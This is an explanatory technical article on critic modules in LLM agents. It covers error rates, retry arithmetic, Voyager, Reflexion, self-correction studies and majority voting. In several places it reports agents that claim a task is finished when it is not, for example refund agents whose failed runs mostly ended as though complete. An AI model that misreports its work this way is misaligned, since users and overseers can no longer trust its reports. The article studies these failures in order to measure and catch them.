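# Critic modules in LLM agents: how an agent measures its own distance from its goal, and how far the measure can be trusted

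## What a critic module is and how its errors are measured

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model writes, such as a database query or a mouse click, and feeds the results back as text for the next call. The model call that proposes or takes the actions is the actor. Many agents also contain a critic module, a second prompt or model call that compares the agent's goal with what seems to have happened. The critic outputs an error signal in the engineering sense, a measured gap between a target and the present state. The agent system produces this signal itself, with no reward from the environment or a person. Developers use the signal to decide when a run may stop, whether to try again, which of several candidates to keep and, in some cases, what to train the model on next, so how much it helps depends on how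 often it is right.

### The loop

Take a customer-service agent with the instruction "cancel the order and refund $40 to the card". The actor looks up the order, cancels it and issues a refund, and each tool call returns some text. From these observations the system assembles a perceived situation, s, which is whatever the critic gets to see of the world: a transcript, tool outputs, a screenshot, a database record. The critic also holds the goal in some form, the goal representation g. This may be the bare instruction, or a checklist (the order is cancelled; a refund of $40 exists; the refund went to the card). The critic then computes a discrepancy:

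d = D(g, s)

Suppose the actor cancelled the order but refunded the $40 as store credit. A critic that gives verdicts returns "not done". One that counts unmet conditions returns 1 out of 3. A critic that scores from 0 to 1 might return 0.67, the share of conditions met, or 0.2 if its prompt gives most weight to where the money goes, because the set-up doesn't specify how to calculate the score. A critic that writes critiques would return something like "The refund went to store credit. Reverse it and refund the card." Numbers make it easy to rank several attempts, while a critique gives the actor its next step. Many systems ask for both.

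D can be a prompt, but d can also come from agreement among repeated samples from the actor, a program that checks a plan against formal constraints, or a model's simulation of what an action would lead to.

Anthropic ships the prompted version in its coding agent, Claude Code. A user types the command /goal followed by a condition, such as that all tests in a certain folder pass. After each of the actor's turns, the program sends the condition (g) and the conversation so far (s) to a small, fast model, which returns a verdict of "met", "not yet met" or "impossible", with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the actor starts another turn with the reason as guidance. The evaluating model doesn't call tools, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the actor's output can demonstrate.

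That advice points to a general weakness of the loop, which calculates the discrepancy d from g and s but not from the true state of the agent's surroundings. In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that never observes this true state directly and instead builds a "belief state" from partial observations. If the actor writes "I have refunded $40 to your card" and the critic reads only the messages, d can be zero even if no money has reached the card.

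### Two ancestors

Control engineers have long built very simple versions of D. A thermostat subtracts its thermometer reading from a set-point, and the difference drives the heating, which shrinks the difference. The part that subtracts is called the comparator, and the whole arrangement is called negative feedback. Perceptual control theory extends this idea to the behaviour of animals and people. *Perceptual Control Theory*, a wiki entry on the AI alignment discussion site Alignment Forum, stresses that such a system controls its perception of a state and not the state itself. The entry also records serious doubts about the theory as psychology, but the point still holds for thermostats. A thermostat mounted above a radiator will keep the air there at 20 degrees and leave the rest of the room cold. An LLM critic has the same problem. Its comparison is also less reliable than a thermostat's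 subtraction, which is practically never wrong, because D is a model call that can misread an accurate s.

The word "critic" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. There the critic is a learned function V(s) that estimates the total reward still to come from state s. After each action the environment pays a reward r and moves to a new state s′, and the learner computes the temporal-difference error

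r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Say that a successful refund pays 1 and that V rates the agent's present state at 0.8. The run ends, the external check finds no money on the card, and r is 0. With nothing left to earn, V(s′) is 0 as well, so the error is −0.8 and the learner lowers its estimate for states of that kind. Two of the three terms are the critic's own guesses. The remaining one comes from outside, and over many runs it pulls the guesses towards the truth.

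A prompted critic has no r, so if it passes the store-credit refund today, nothing in the loop makes it less likely to do so tomorrow. The two signals also differ in that the temporal-difference error measures surprise, while d measures distance from the goal. An agent that is far from its goal, exactly as predicted, has a temporal-difference error of zero but a large d.

Formal descriptions of LLM agents still tend to include a reward. In the cycle Lin and colleagues describe, the environment returns a reward after every action. Benchmarks come with code that does this, but usually nobody has written such code for an agent working in a real shop.

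A critic trained on reward can output text instead of the conventional number. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) use one LLM as both actor and critic, with a different prompt for each role. They train the critic to predict a short summary of how the rest of the run will go, including the final reward. The training target combines the reward and next step that actually occurred with the critic's own prediction from there onwards, which applies the temporal-difference idea to text. Real outcomes therefore shape the resulting critique, though it may look much like one from an untrained, prompted critic.

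### Degrees of endogeneity

An endogenous error signal is a discrepancy that the agent system computes without external reward. As the last example suggests, a signal can be more or less endogenous, depending on how much information from outside the actor goes into d.

At one extreme, d is the actor's own claim to have finished. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) ran agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations with a database behind them and a hidden check of the result. In one batch of 229 retail runs, 137 failed the check, and 131 of those had ended as though complete, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a claim of completion. Using the absence of a claim to detect failure would therefore have caught only 6 of the 137 failed runs.

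A critic can also be a separate prompt that reads the transcript. Zhang and colleagues added a very simple one, using the same model as the actor. It saw at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the database. It rejected 83 of the 137 failed runs (61%) and 16 of the 92 successful ones (17%). That is a large improvement over the actor's own claim for less than a cent per run, and it suggests that much of the problem with that claim is that nobody asked the model separately whether the task had succeeded. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a feature of its agent platform, describes a fuller version. A grader checks the finished work against a written rubric in its own context window, so that the actor's earlier choices do not influence it, and explains which criteria passed or failed. The actor then revises the work, for up to three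 iterations by default.

A critic with tools can inspect the environment directly. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), the critic is an agent that runs in a copy of the actor's environment. It is prompted to stop pursuing the task, check the work so far against the live state of the apps, and read without changing anything. It then returns a critique, a verdict and, if the verdict is "incorrect", a corrected next step for the actor to run. In the refund example, such a critic could open the payment record and see where the $40 went.

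An evaluator that can observe more of the result may still judge it badly. An Anthropic engineering post on building applications with long-running agents describes an evaluator that clicks through the finished application in a browser and grades it on several criteria, each with a hard threshold. Early versions found real bugs and then approved the work anyway. The grades looked reasonable to the engineer only after several rounds of comparing the evaluator's logs with a human's judgement and rewriting its prompt. The post still recommends separating the evaluator from the actor, arguing that it is far easier to make a standalone evaluator sceptical than to make an actor critical of its own work.

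The least endogenous critics are those trained on past outcomes, such as Hong and colleagues' critic. Process reward models, which developers fine-tune to predict whether each step of a trajectory (the full record of a run) is correct, also belong in this group when their labels come from outcomes. Such a critic still receives no reward for the current run. It relies on what it learned from earlier rewards, which helps to the extent that the current task resembles the earlier ones.

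### Two error rates and a ranking measure

Measuring a critic requires an external reward to compare it with, such as a test suite, a database check or a human label. The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of failed attempts that the critic passes. The false rejection rate is the share of successful attempts that it fails. The acceptance rate of successes, a, is one minus the false rejection rate and is often easier to work with. Much of the literature calls a the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. *E-valuator* (2025), a paper on statistical guarantees for critics of agents, uses "false alarm rate" for false rejections. Neither error rate is very informative alone, since a critic that passes every attempt has a false rejection rate of zero.

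Published error rates vary considerably. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on noisy verifiers, cites an LLM verifier with 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and concludes that model-based verifiers tend to err towards accepting. It also cites a trained reward model that errs strongly towards rejecting, with 2.0% false acceptances and 39.2% false rejections. The verifier in *AgentSynth* (2025), which returns a verdict and a completion score from 0 to 1 for computer-use tasks, accepted 12% of near misses and 94% of harmless variants.

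The AgentSynth figure may not apply to other kinds of failure, because f depends on which failures the critic judges. The near misses were successful runs that the researchers had altered slightly, for example by saving a file under an almost correct name. An actor's natural failures often include a confident explanation of why the task is done. Critics also wrongly accept some inputs far more often than they accept ordinary mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when answers were replaced with single symbols or stock reasoning openers, the average false acceptance rate of Llama-3-70B as a judge rose to 80.6%.

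Error rates with similar names can also measure different things. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) tested programs that small models had written, first against public tests that decided whether to try again, then against final tests. For one model, Ornith, it lists "false accept" as 25 of 69. The 69 are the accepted programs, so 36% of acceptances were wrong. All 39 rejected programs were failures too, so the false acceptance rate as used here, the share of failed programs that were accepted, is 25 of 64, or 39%. The two rates are close in this case, but they can differ greatly for an actor that mostly fails, as the arithmetic of retries will show.

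When a critic returns a score, turning it into a verdict requires a threshold, and the error rates depend on which threshold is chosen. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate successes from failures without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, so scoring at random would give 0.5. Suppose three successful attempts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two failed ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.83. With these scores, a threshold of 0.75 rejects one of the three successes and accepts no failures, while a threshold of 0.35 accepts all three successes and one of the two failures.

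A critic's AUROC can be high partly because the critic recognises easy tasks. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined a scored verifier on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The verifier's AUROC was 0.79 over all attempts pooled and 0.75 among attempts at the same task. The pooled figure was higher because tasks that the actor often solved also received higher scores on average. The lower figure applies when an agent must choose among its own attempts at one task.

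### What a critic is worth when the agent can try again

The simplest use of a critic is to retry until it accepts. Let p be the actor's success rate on a single attempt. An attempt is successful and accepted with probability pa, and failed but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Write q for the sum of the two, the probability that the critic accepts at all. With probability 1 − q the agent starts over, and if attempts are independent it then faces exactly the same odds as before. The probability that the run finally ends in a success is therefore

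pa + (1 − q)pa + (1 − q)²pa + … = pa / q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

This exceeds p whenever a > q. Since q is a weighted average of a and f, that condition is equivalent to a > f, except in the trivial cases p = 0 and p = 1. A critic that passes successes and failures equally often therefore does not improve the result, however many attempts it triggers.

If a critic accepts 90% of successful attempts (a = 0.9) and 40% of failed ones (f = 0.4), and the actor succeeds on 60% of attempts (p = 0.6), then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.16), or 77%, of accepted attempts are successes. With the same critic and an actor at p = 0.2, the share falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.32), or 36%, because failures now outnumber successes four to one and the critic still accepts 40% of them. In both cases the critic multiplies the odds of success by a/f, here 2.25. This is why false acceptances usually deserve more attention than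 false rejections. For the weaker actor, removing all false rejections raises the share of successes from 36% to only 38%, while cutting f to 0.1 raises it to 69%.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the difference between this limit and p the "verifier gain", and tested whether it predicts the gain measured in practice. They paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as verifiers and let each solver try up to ten times. The predicted gains correlated well with the measured ones, and better at ten attempts than at three, as expected of a limit.

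If the agent has at most N attempts, and the task counts as a failure when the critic accepts none of them, the probability of success is the same limit multiplied by 1 − (1 − q)^N. For the weaker actor above, N = 1 gives 18%, below the 20% it achieves without a critic. With only one attempt, a critic can never raise the success rate, because it can only withhold work. It can still be worth having if a wrong refund is worse than an unfinished one.

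A false acceptance is final, because the agent stops working on a task once the critic accepts its answer. In the experiment with small models and public tests, Ornith's first answers passed the public tests on 54 of 72 tasks, but 17 of those 54 failed the final tests. The loop could therefore have solved at most 55 tasks, even if every second attempt had succeeded.

All of this arithmetic assumes a kind of independence that attempts by one model at one task seldom have. The simplest reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose p = 0.6 is an average because the actor always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. Retrying then yields 60% rather than the predicted 77%, because on a task the actor can't solve, the loop runs until the critic wrongly accepts an answer. Real tasks fall between this extreme and uniform difficulty. Iyengar cites a model that solves competition problems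 27% of the time on average. Ten independent attempts at that rate would include a correct one 96% of the time, but the measured rates for individual problems give 61%, since the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that in code generation, too, the easy tasks leave the loop within a few attempts, and false acceptances are more likely among the harder ones that remain.

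The critic's own rates also vary from task to task. *VerifierBench* (2026) studied checking programs that LLMs write for agent tasks and found that between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every attempt at their task, good or bad. An average a of 0.7 may therefore combine many tasks where a is near 1 with some where a = 0. On the tasks where a = 0, a retry loop spends money without ever getting a correct attempt accepted.

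Asking the critic several times and taking a majority vote helps less than one might hope, because voting amplifies whatever verdict most calls already return. If a judge accepts a wrong answer on 60% of separate calls, a large enough panel of such calls will accept it almost every time. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 passed at least six of eight LLM judges. Voting also amplifies the acceptance of correct answers, so extra votes raise the limit only if they multiply true acceptances by more than false ones. Iyengar found that real judges failed this condition on MATH-500 and met it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

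The actor and the critic may also make the same mistakes, most obviously when they are the same model. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that verification helped least when a model checked its own solutions and most when the verifier came from a different model family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Stronger solvers gained no more from checking themselves than weaker ones did. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because recent reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs and in 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. The explanation is plausible, but a count of phrases is weak evidence for it.

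An agent that acts on the world, unlike a model answering mathematics problems, may not be able to retry from the same starting point. Zhang and colleagues point out that rejecting a run at its end may leave earlier refunds and cancellations in place. If the first attempt cancelled an order and paid $40 in store credit, and the critic rightly rejects it, the second attempt begins with the order cancelled and the $40 paid. This is a different task with a different p, and an actor that simply repeats the original instruction will pay the customer twice.

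## Voyager and Reflexion: a second prompt that judges the attempt

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent for the video game Minecraft in which a separate prompt judges each attempt. If the agent fails to make a pickaxe, it still has the wood it collected and can carry on from there. Reflexion, from the same year, added a written memory of past failures. Both ran mainly on GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but products such as Claude Code's /goal command still separate acting from judging.

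### A critic that reads the inventory

Voyager has no fixed goal. One GPT-4 prompt, which Wang and colleagues call the curriculum, proposes a task, such as mining three wood logs, based on what the player already has. A second GPT-4 prompt, the actor, writes a short JavaScript program that controls the player. After the program runs, a third prompt, the critic, receives the task (g) and the player's state (s), which includes the inventory, equipment, position, health, hunger and nearby blocks. The critic returns its reasoning and a true-or-false verdict on whether the player completed the task. If it judges that the player failed, it also returns a critique.

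The critic's prompt contains worked examples. In one, the task is to craft a wooden pickaxe, and the inventory holds a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks. In the sample answer, the reasoning is that the player has enough material but hasn't made the pickaxe, "success" is set to false, and the advice is to craft it at the table from three planks and two sticks. The actor's next prompt includes the critic's advice along with any error messages. Once the critic accepts the attempt, Voyager stores the program in a library for later tasks. After four unsuccessful rounds, it gets a different task from the curriculum.

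Voyager's critic has a better s than most critics, because it comes straight from the game and the inventory is correct. But s describes only the final state, so the critic has to infer what happened. The worked examples treat rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the player killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar as proof that the player ate. But the flesh could come from an earlier fight, and a player who was never hungry also has a full bar. Wang and colleagues acknowledge occasional errors and give an example of a false rejection, in which the critic did not recognise spider string as a sign that the player had beaten a spider. False acceptances probably do more harm, because a faulty program then enters the library and later programs may call it.

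When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the number of distinct items the agent discovered fell by 73%, a larger drop than when they removed error messages or the game's feedback. Without the critic, the agent couldn't tell when a task was done, so it spent four rounds of programming on every task, including those it had solved in the first round. The 73% drop therefore reflects the value of knowing when to stop as well as the value of the critique.

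The critic also needs a goal it can check. Wang and colleagues gave the same critic to a Minecraft version of Reflexion and told the agent to explore the world and get as many items as possible. It collected five distinct items in each of three runs. AutoGPT, which has no critic and breaks its goal into subgoals, collected 11 in one run and more than 20 in each of the other two, and Voyager collected about 63. These systems differ in other ways too, but no inventory can satisfy "as many as possible", so a verdict on that goal gives the actor little guidance.

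### Where Reflexion's signal came from

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the critic into two parts. An evaluator passes or fails the attempt. After a failure, another prompt gives the model the trajectory and the verdict and has it write a short reflection on what went wrong. The reflection is added to a memory of at most three, which the actor reads before its next attempt.

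In one household task from ALFWorld, a set of text games, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, took the mug to desk 2 and tried to switch on the lamp, which wasn't there. The reflection gave the order of the search as the cause of the failure, which is doubtful, but it also included the lamp's location. On the second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1 and succeeded. Shinn and colleagues reset the game between attempts, but the refund agent in the previous section has no such reset.

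How much of this counts as self-evaluation depends on the evaluator, and Shinn and colleagues used a different one for each kind of benchmark:

| Benchmark | Where the verdict came from | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 household tasks | The game signals completion; a fixed rule or a GPT prompt spots attempts that are going nowhere | about 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, 100 questions needing several facts | Exact match with the answer key | 39% | 51% |
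| HumanEval, Python programs | Tests the model wrote itself | 80% | 91% |
| MBPP, Python programs | Tests the model wrote itself | 80% | 77% |

The ALFWorld rule is a crude one that ends an attempt if the agent has repeated an action with the same result more than three times or has taken more than 30 actions. It works because the game recognises success, so the rule doesn't have to. On HotpotQA, an external reward based on the answer key judges the attempt. In the terms of the previous section, the answer key is a critic with a = 1 and f = 0, so the agent never abandons a right answer or settles for a wrong one. The gain on HotpotQA therefore measures how well the actor uses feedback. Written reflections contributed to that gain. In a version of the test that supplied the relevant passages, agents that wrote reflections improved by 8 points more than agents that only reread their last attempt.

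Only the programming results depend on a signal the agent produced itself. The model wrote up to six tests for each problem, and an interpreter ran the program against them. Shinn and colleagues report false positive rates of 1.4% on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, but these are the shares of *accepted* programs that were wrong. Of the programs the tests rejected, 40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP were correct.

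The false acceptance rate f follows from these figures. If a share u of the MBPP programs passed the tests, the overall accuracy is

0.84u + 0.59(1 − u)

Setting this to 0.77, the accuracy with Reflexion, gives u = 0.72 and f = 0.16 × 0.72 / 0.23, or 50%. Setting it to the baseline of 0.80 gives 67%. The tests therefore let through at least half of the wrong programs, although the headline rate is 16.3%. On HumanEval, the same calculation puts f between 5% and 14%.

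Shinn and colleagues blame the poor MBPP result on these false acceptances. That can explain why the score didn't improve, but hardly why it fell, because a wrong program that passes the tests is left unchanged. If the three-point drop is more than chance, it must come from correct programs that the tests rejected and the actor then broke. They had hoped that the agent would notice a faulty test and leave its program alone, but on MBPP it apparently didn't do so often enough.

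Reflexion also tested GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust programming problems with parts of the system removed. GPT-4 solved 60% unaided, 60% with tests alone, 52% with reflection alone, and 68% with both. Reflection alone lowered the score because the agent could not tell which programs already worked and kept editing them. A difference of eight points is only four problems, but a larger experiment soon found the same pattern.

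### Revising answers without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much a model's review of its own answers helps when it has no tests, labels or tools to draw on. They prompted a model to answer a question, then to review its answer and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. They used GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) and HotpotQA, three benchmarks on which earlier work had reported large gains.

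Those earlier gains had relied on oracle labels, meaning that the experimenters used the correct answer to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both ways (accuracy in %):

| | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5, after two reviews | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5, reviews with oracle labels | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
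| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, after two reviews | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4, reviews with oracle labels | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |

Every score rose with labels and fell without them. The labels could hardly have lowered a score, since they allowed only wrong answers to be revised. On a multiple-choice test, a model that learns its answer is wrong can also just pick another option. Some of the differences are small. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per benchmark (100 on HotpotQA), so its two-point loss on CommonSenseQA amounts to four questions. GPT-3.5's score on the same benchmark fell much further. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so that a request to review the answer pushes the model towards one of them.

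Two further models scored lower after reviewing their answers, whichever of three wordings the review prompt used. GPT-4-Turbo ended between half a point and three points below its first answers, and Llama-2 lost at least 20 points.

A little arithmetic shows why a good actor has so much to lose. Let x be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that a review puts right, and c the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

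(1 − x)r − xc

At x = 0.5, the review helps whenever r exceeds c. At x = 0.955, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, r would have to be more than 21 times c.

A second flaw in earlier work was a vague first prompt. On a writing task with set requirements, a method called Self-Refine had raised the score from 44 to 67. Huang and colleagues found that its review prompt spelled out requirements that the first prompt had left unclear. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any revision, and revision lowered the score to 75.1. An agent developer can make the same mistake by giving the critic a detailed checklist and the actor a one-line instruction. The critic will then seem very useful, but giving the actor the checklist might have worked better.

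Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods that depend on oracle labels. This is fair for HotpotQA but not for the programming results, which used no labels. The programming feedback still relied on more than the model's opinion, because an interpreter ran the code.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A revision can fail because the model didn't find the error or because it couldn't repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, measured the two separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple puzzles, such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects, and each solution was labelled with its first wrong step, if any. Human annotators with no special expertise labelled four of the five kinds of puzzle and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located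 the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases.

When a model judged each step in a separate call, it found more of the real errors, but it also flagged many more solutions that had no errors. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each extra call adds another chance of a false alarm. The same would apply to an agent whose critic judges every action.

To test repair, they told PaLM 2 where the first error was. The model rewrote that step, with up to eight tries at producing something different, and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Rewriting a randomly chosen step corrected only 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped. But most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model was given the exact location, so "can correct them" overstates the result.

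Repair could also lose correct answers, because some solutions reach the right answer despite a faulty step. On the shuffled-objects puzzle, Tyen and colleagues calculate that the procedure would raise an actor's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower that of a 99% accurate actor to 92.8%. Repairing harmless errors can therefore make a strong actor less accurate, even if the error-finder is infallible.

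### Newer models

These 2023 scores do not describe current models, and even then models made few errors on GSM8K. Most of the later evidence comes from harder material. *MatSciBench* (2025) had five models that do not reason at length before answering answer materials-science questions, then review and revise their answers. Revision worsened 342 answers and improved 233, a net loss of 2.1 percentage points. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was a review that reported a nonexistent problem. The loss was greatest on easy questions (2.6 points) and smallest on hard ones (1.1), as expected if review mostly harms answers that were already right.

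Two years later there were still losses, though much smaller than Llama-2's. Models that do reason at length may be different if, as Lu and colleagues suspect, they already check their work while solving a problem. According to a summary in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors are deeper. This is plausible because a strong model has few easy mistakes left to correct when it reviews its answer, but the study calls for larger samples and more models.

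Error-finding has become a benchmark task. *FLAWS* (2025) asks models to find errors that an LLM has inserted into scientific papers. GPT-5 ranked first on errors in algorithms and proofs and on faulty assumptions, though a DeepSeek model nearly matched it on faulty assumptions. These rankings use relative scores, which don't measure how often any model would catch an error.

Some prompt designers now try to prevent false critiques. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model not to assume the answer is right or wrong, to report an error only if it can name a specific one, and not to propose a new answer. This should lower c, the share of right answers changed to wrong ones, but the critic will probably also miss some real errors.

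### The same model or a different one

In Voyager and in Huang and colleagues' experiments, one model judged its own work, which is a concern for two reasons. First, the actor and critic may share a blind spot. An actor that treats store credit as a refund to the card will issue store credit, and a critic built on the same model may well agree that the task is done. Second, the critic may favour work because it resembles what the critic would have written.

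A blind spot and a preference would affect the error rates differently. A blind spot raises f, but only for mistakes that the critic would have made itself. A preference makes the critic accept more of the model's own work, good and bad, so both a and f rise. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong answers when the answers resemble the verifiers' own solutions, which fits either explanation. Telling the two apart would require two models of similar ability to judge the same set of successes and failures from both models.

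In Tyen and colleagues' tests, a critic's ability evidently mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the solutions. PaLM 2 wrote all the puzzle solutions and found 23.7% of the error locations when it judged them step by step. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-3.5 found 14.8% and GPT-4 found 52.9%. Training also helped. A much smaller version of PaLM 2, trained to locate errors in four kinds of puzzle and tested on the fifth, beat the prompted larger version on four of the five. On word sorting it scored 22.3% against 11.7%, still far below the 60–70% accuracy at which repairs began to outweigh damage on most puzzles in Tyen and colleagues' simulations.

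A strong critic cannot make up for a weak actor. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write Voyager's programs and kept GPT-4 as the critic, the agent found less than a fifth as many items as it did with GPT-4 in both roles. Adding more copies of the same model also adds little independence. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's answers on GSM8K for two rounds, which took nine responses and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

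*LLM-Cave* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a critic that judges each move before the agent makes it, which matters when a mistake is final. The agent explores a small grid in search of gold. A breeze means that a neighbouring square hides a pit, and a stench means that one hides a monster. The planner proposes a move, and a second prompt to the same model scores it from 0 to 1 and may suggest an alternative. If the score is below 0.7, the agent makes the critic's move instead. Nothing checks the critic's move, so if the critic wrongly rejects a safe move, the agent can fall into a pit that the planner would have avoided.

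With GPT-4o-mini as both actor and critic, the success rate rose from 44.0% to 50.7%, and the time per step doubled. Li and colleagues call the gains consistent, but each figure comes from 150 runs, so the difference is ten successes and could easily be due to chance. If we treat the runs as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the gain is about −5 to +18 percentage points. A better actor made a clearer difference. Without a critic, o1-mini reached 65.3%, although it took about three times as long per step as GPT-4o-mini with one.

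Google added a critic to its coding agent Jules in August 2025. The announcement, *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025), describes a critic that reads the finished patch and its description in a single pass, before the user sees either. It flags problems but does not fix them. Jules revises the patch, and the critic can review it again until it finds no more problems. The announcement's examples include a change that silently drops a required field, and a patch that passes every test but would fail on other inputs. A test suite can miss such errors, so a critic that reads code could be useful even where external checks exist.

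Whether it does so on balance depends on how often it flags good code, because each false alarm sends a working patch back for changes. Korevec and colleagues give no error rates and do not name the model that runs the critic. They advise users to keep reviewing the code themselves. In this first version, the critic also had to predict how a patch would behave on new inputs just by reading it. Google planned to give later versions tools such as a code interpreter, so that the critic could run the patch.

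## Self-consistency: agreement among samples as a score

A developer can also check an answer without a critic prompt by asking the actor the same question several times and counting how often the answers match. Language models pick each word partly at random, so repeated samples follow different lines of reasoning. If several of them reach the same answer, it may deserve more trust than one that appears only once. The method needs no judge, tests or training, only the extra samples.

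### The vote and the score

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the procedure for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. The model writes N chains of reasoning, a parser extracts the final answer from each, and the procedure returns the most frequent one. One example asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it ignored the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains calculated the distance in different ways, and both got the correct answer of 25 miles.

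With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2, a much smaller model, gained only three points. Five or ten samples usually brought most of the gain. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for that chain of reasoning, adjusted for length, made almost no difference, because the probabilities were about equal.

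The vote also produces a score. If n₁ samples give the first answer, n₂ the second and so on, the share of the largest group is its count divided by N, and one minus that share can serve as the discrepancy d. Wang and colleagues found that this share correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K and proposed treating a low share as a sign that the model doesn't know. Another option is the entropy over the groups,

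H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ = nₖ / N

which is zero when all samples agree and grows as they scatter. If five samples split 3–2, the largest share is 60% and the entropy is 0.97 bits. If they split 3–1–1, the share is still 60%, but the entropy is 1.37 bits.

In both versions, the goal representation g enters only through the actor's prompt, and no step checks an answer against g or the state of the world.

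### What voting amplifies

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent sample is right with probability 0.6. The majority of five samples is then right with probability

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.68

A majority vote over five independent samples is right 68% of the time if each sample is right with probability 0.6, but only 32% of the time if that probability is 0.4. With 25 samples, the figures become 85% and 15%. Voting makes the actor more likely to settle on the answer it already gives most often, whether or not that answer is right. If the actor faces equal numbers of both kinds of question, it gets half of them right with or without a vote.

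The agreement score measures only how much the model's answers vary, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of question. Five samples are unanimous about 9% of the time on both kinds, and every other split is also as common on one as on the other. But a unanimous answer is right 88% of the time on the first kind and 12% of the time on the second.

Wang and colleagues' large gains depended on wrong answers being more scattered than right ones, which is likely when a question has many possible answers. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and six wrong ones 10% each, the right answer wins the vote. It loses when many chains make the same natural mistake. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on majority votes as a training reward, gives the example of 32 samples in which 18 share one wrong answer, 10 are right and four are wrong in other ways, so the vote picks the wrong answer.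 Shen and colleagues also trained a separate judge on labelled questions and used its scores to choose among 32 candidates. This beat the plain majority in all six set-ups, by 0.2 to 6.7 points, though they had picked the scoring rule using the same questions on which they made the comparison.

Voting can also do harm in practice. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, cites a 2026 study by Bahuguna in which voting lowered small models' accuracy on most hard science problems. Such a drop is expected on questions where a model's most common answer is wrong, because voting tends to select that answer.

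### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting matches is easy when the answers are numbers. With free text, "I refunded $40 to your card" and "Your card has been credited with $40" would count as a disagreement without a method that compares meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, groups answers that imply each other. A small language-inference model predicts whether each answer in a pair follows from the other, and the two share a group only if both do. "I issued a refund" follows from both sentences above but doesn't imply either of them, so it gets its own group. The score is the entropy over these groups. SelfCheckGPT, a related method from 2023, uses disagreement between samples to flag invented facts without a reference text.

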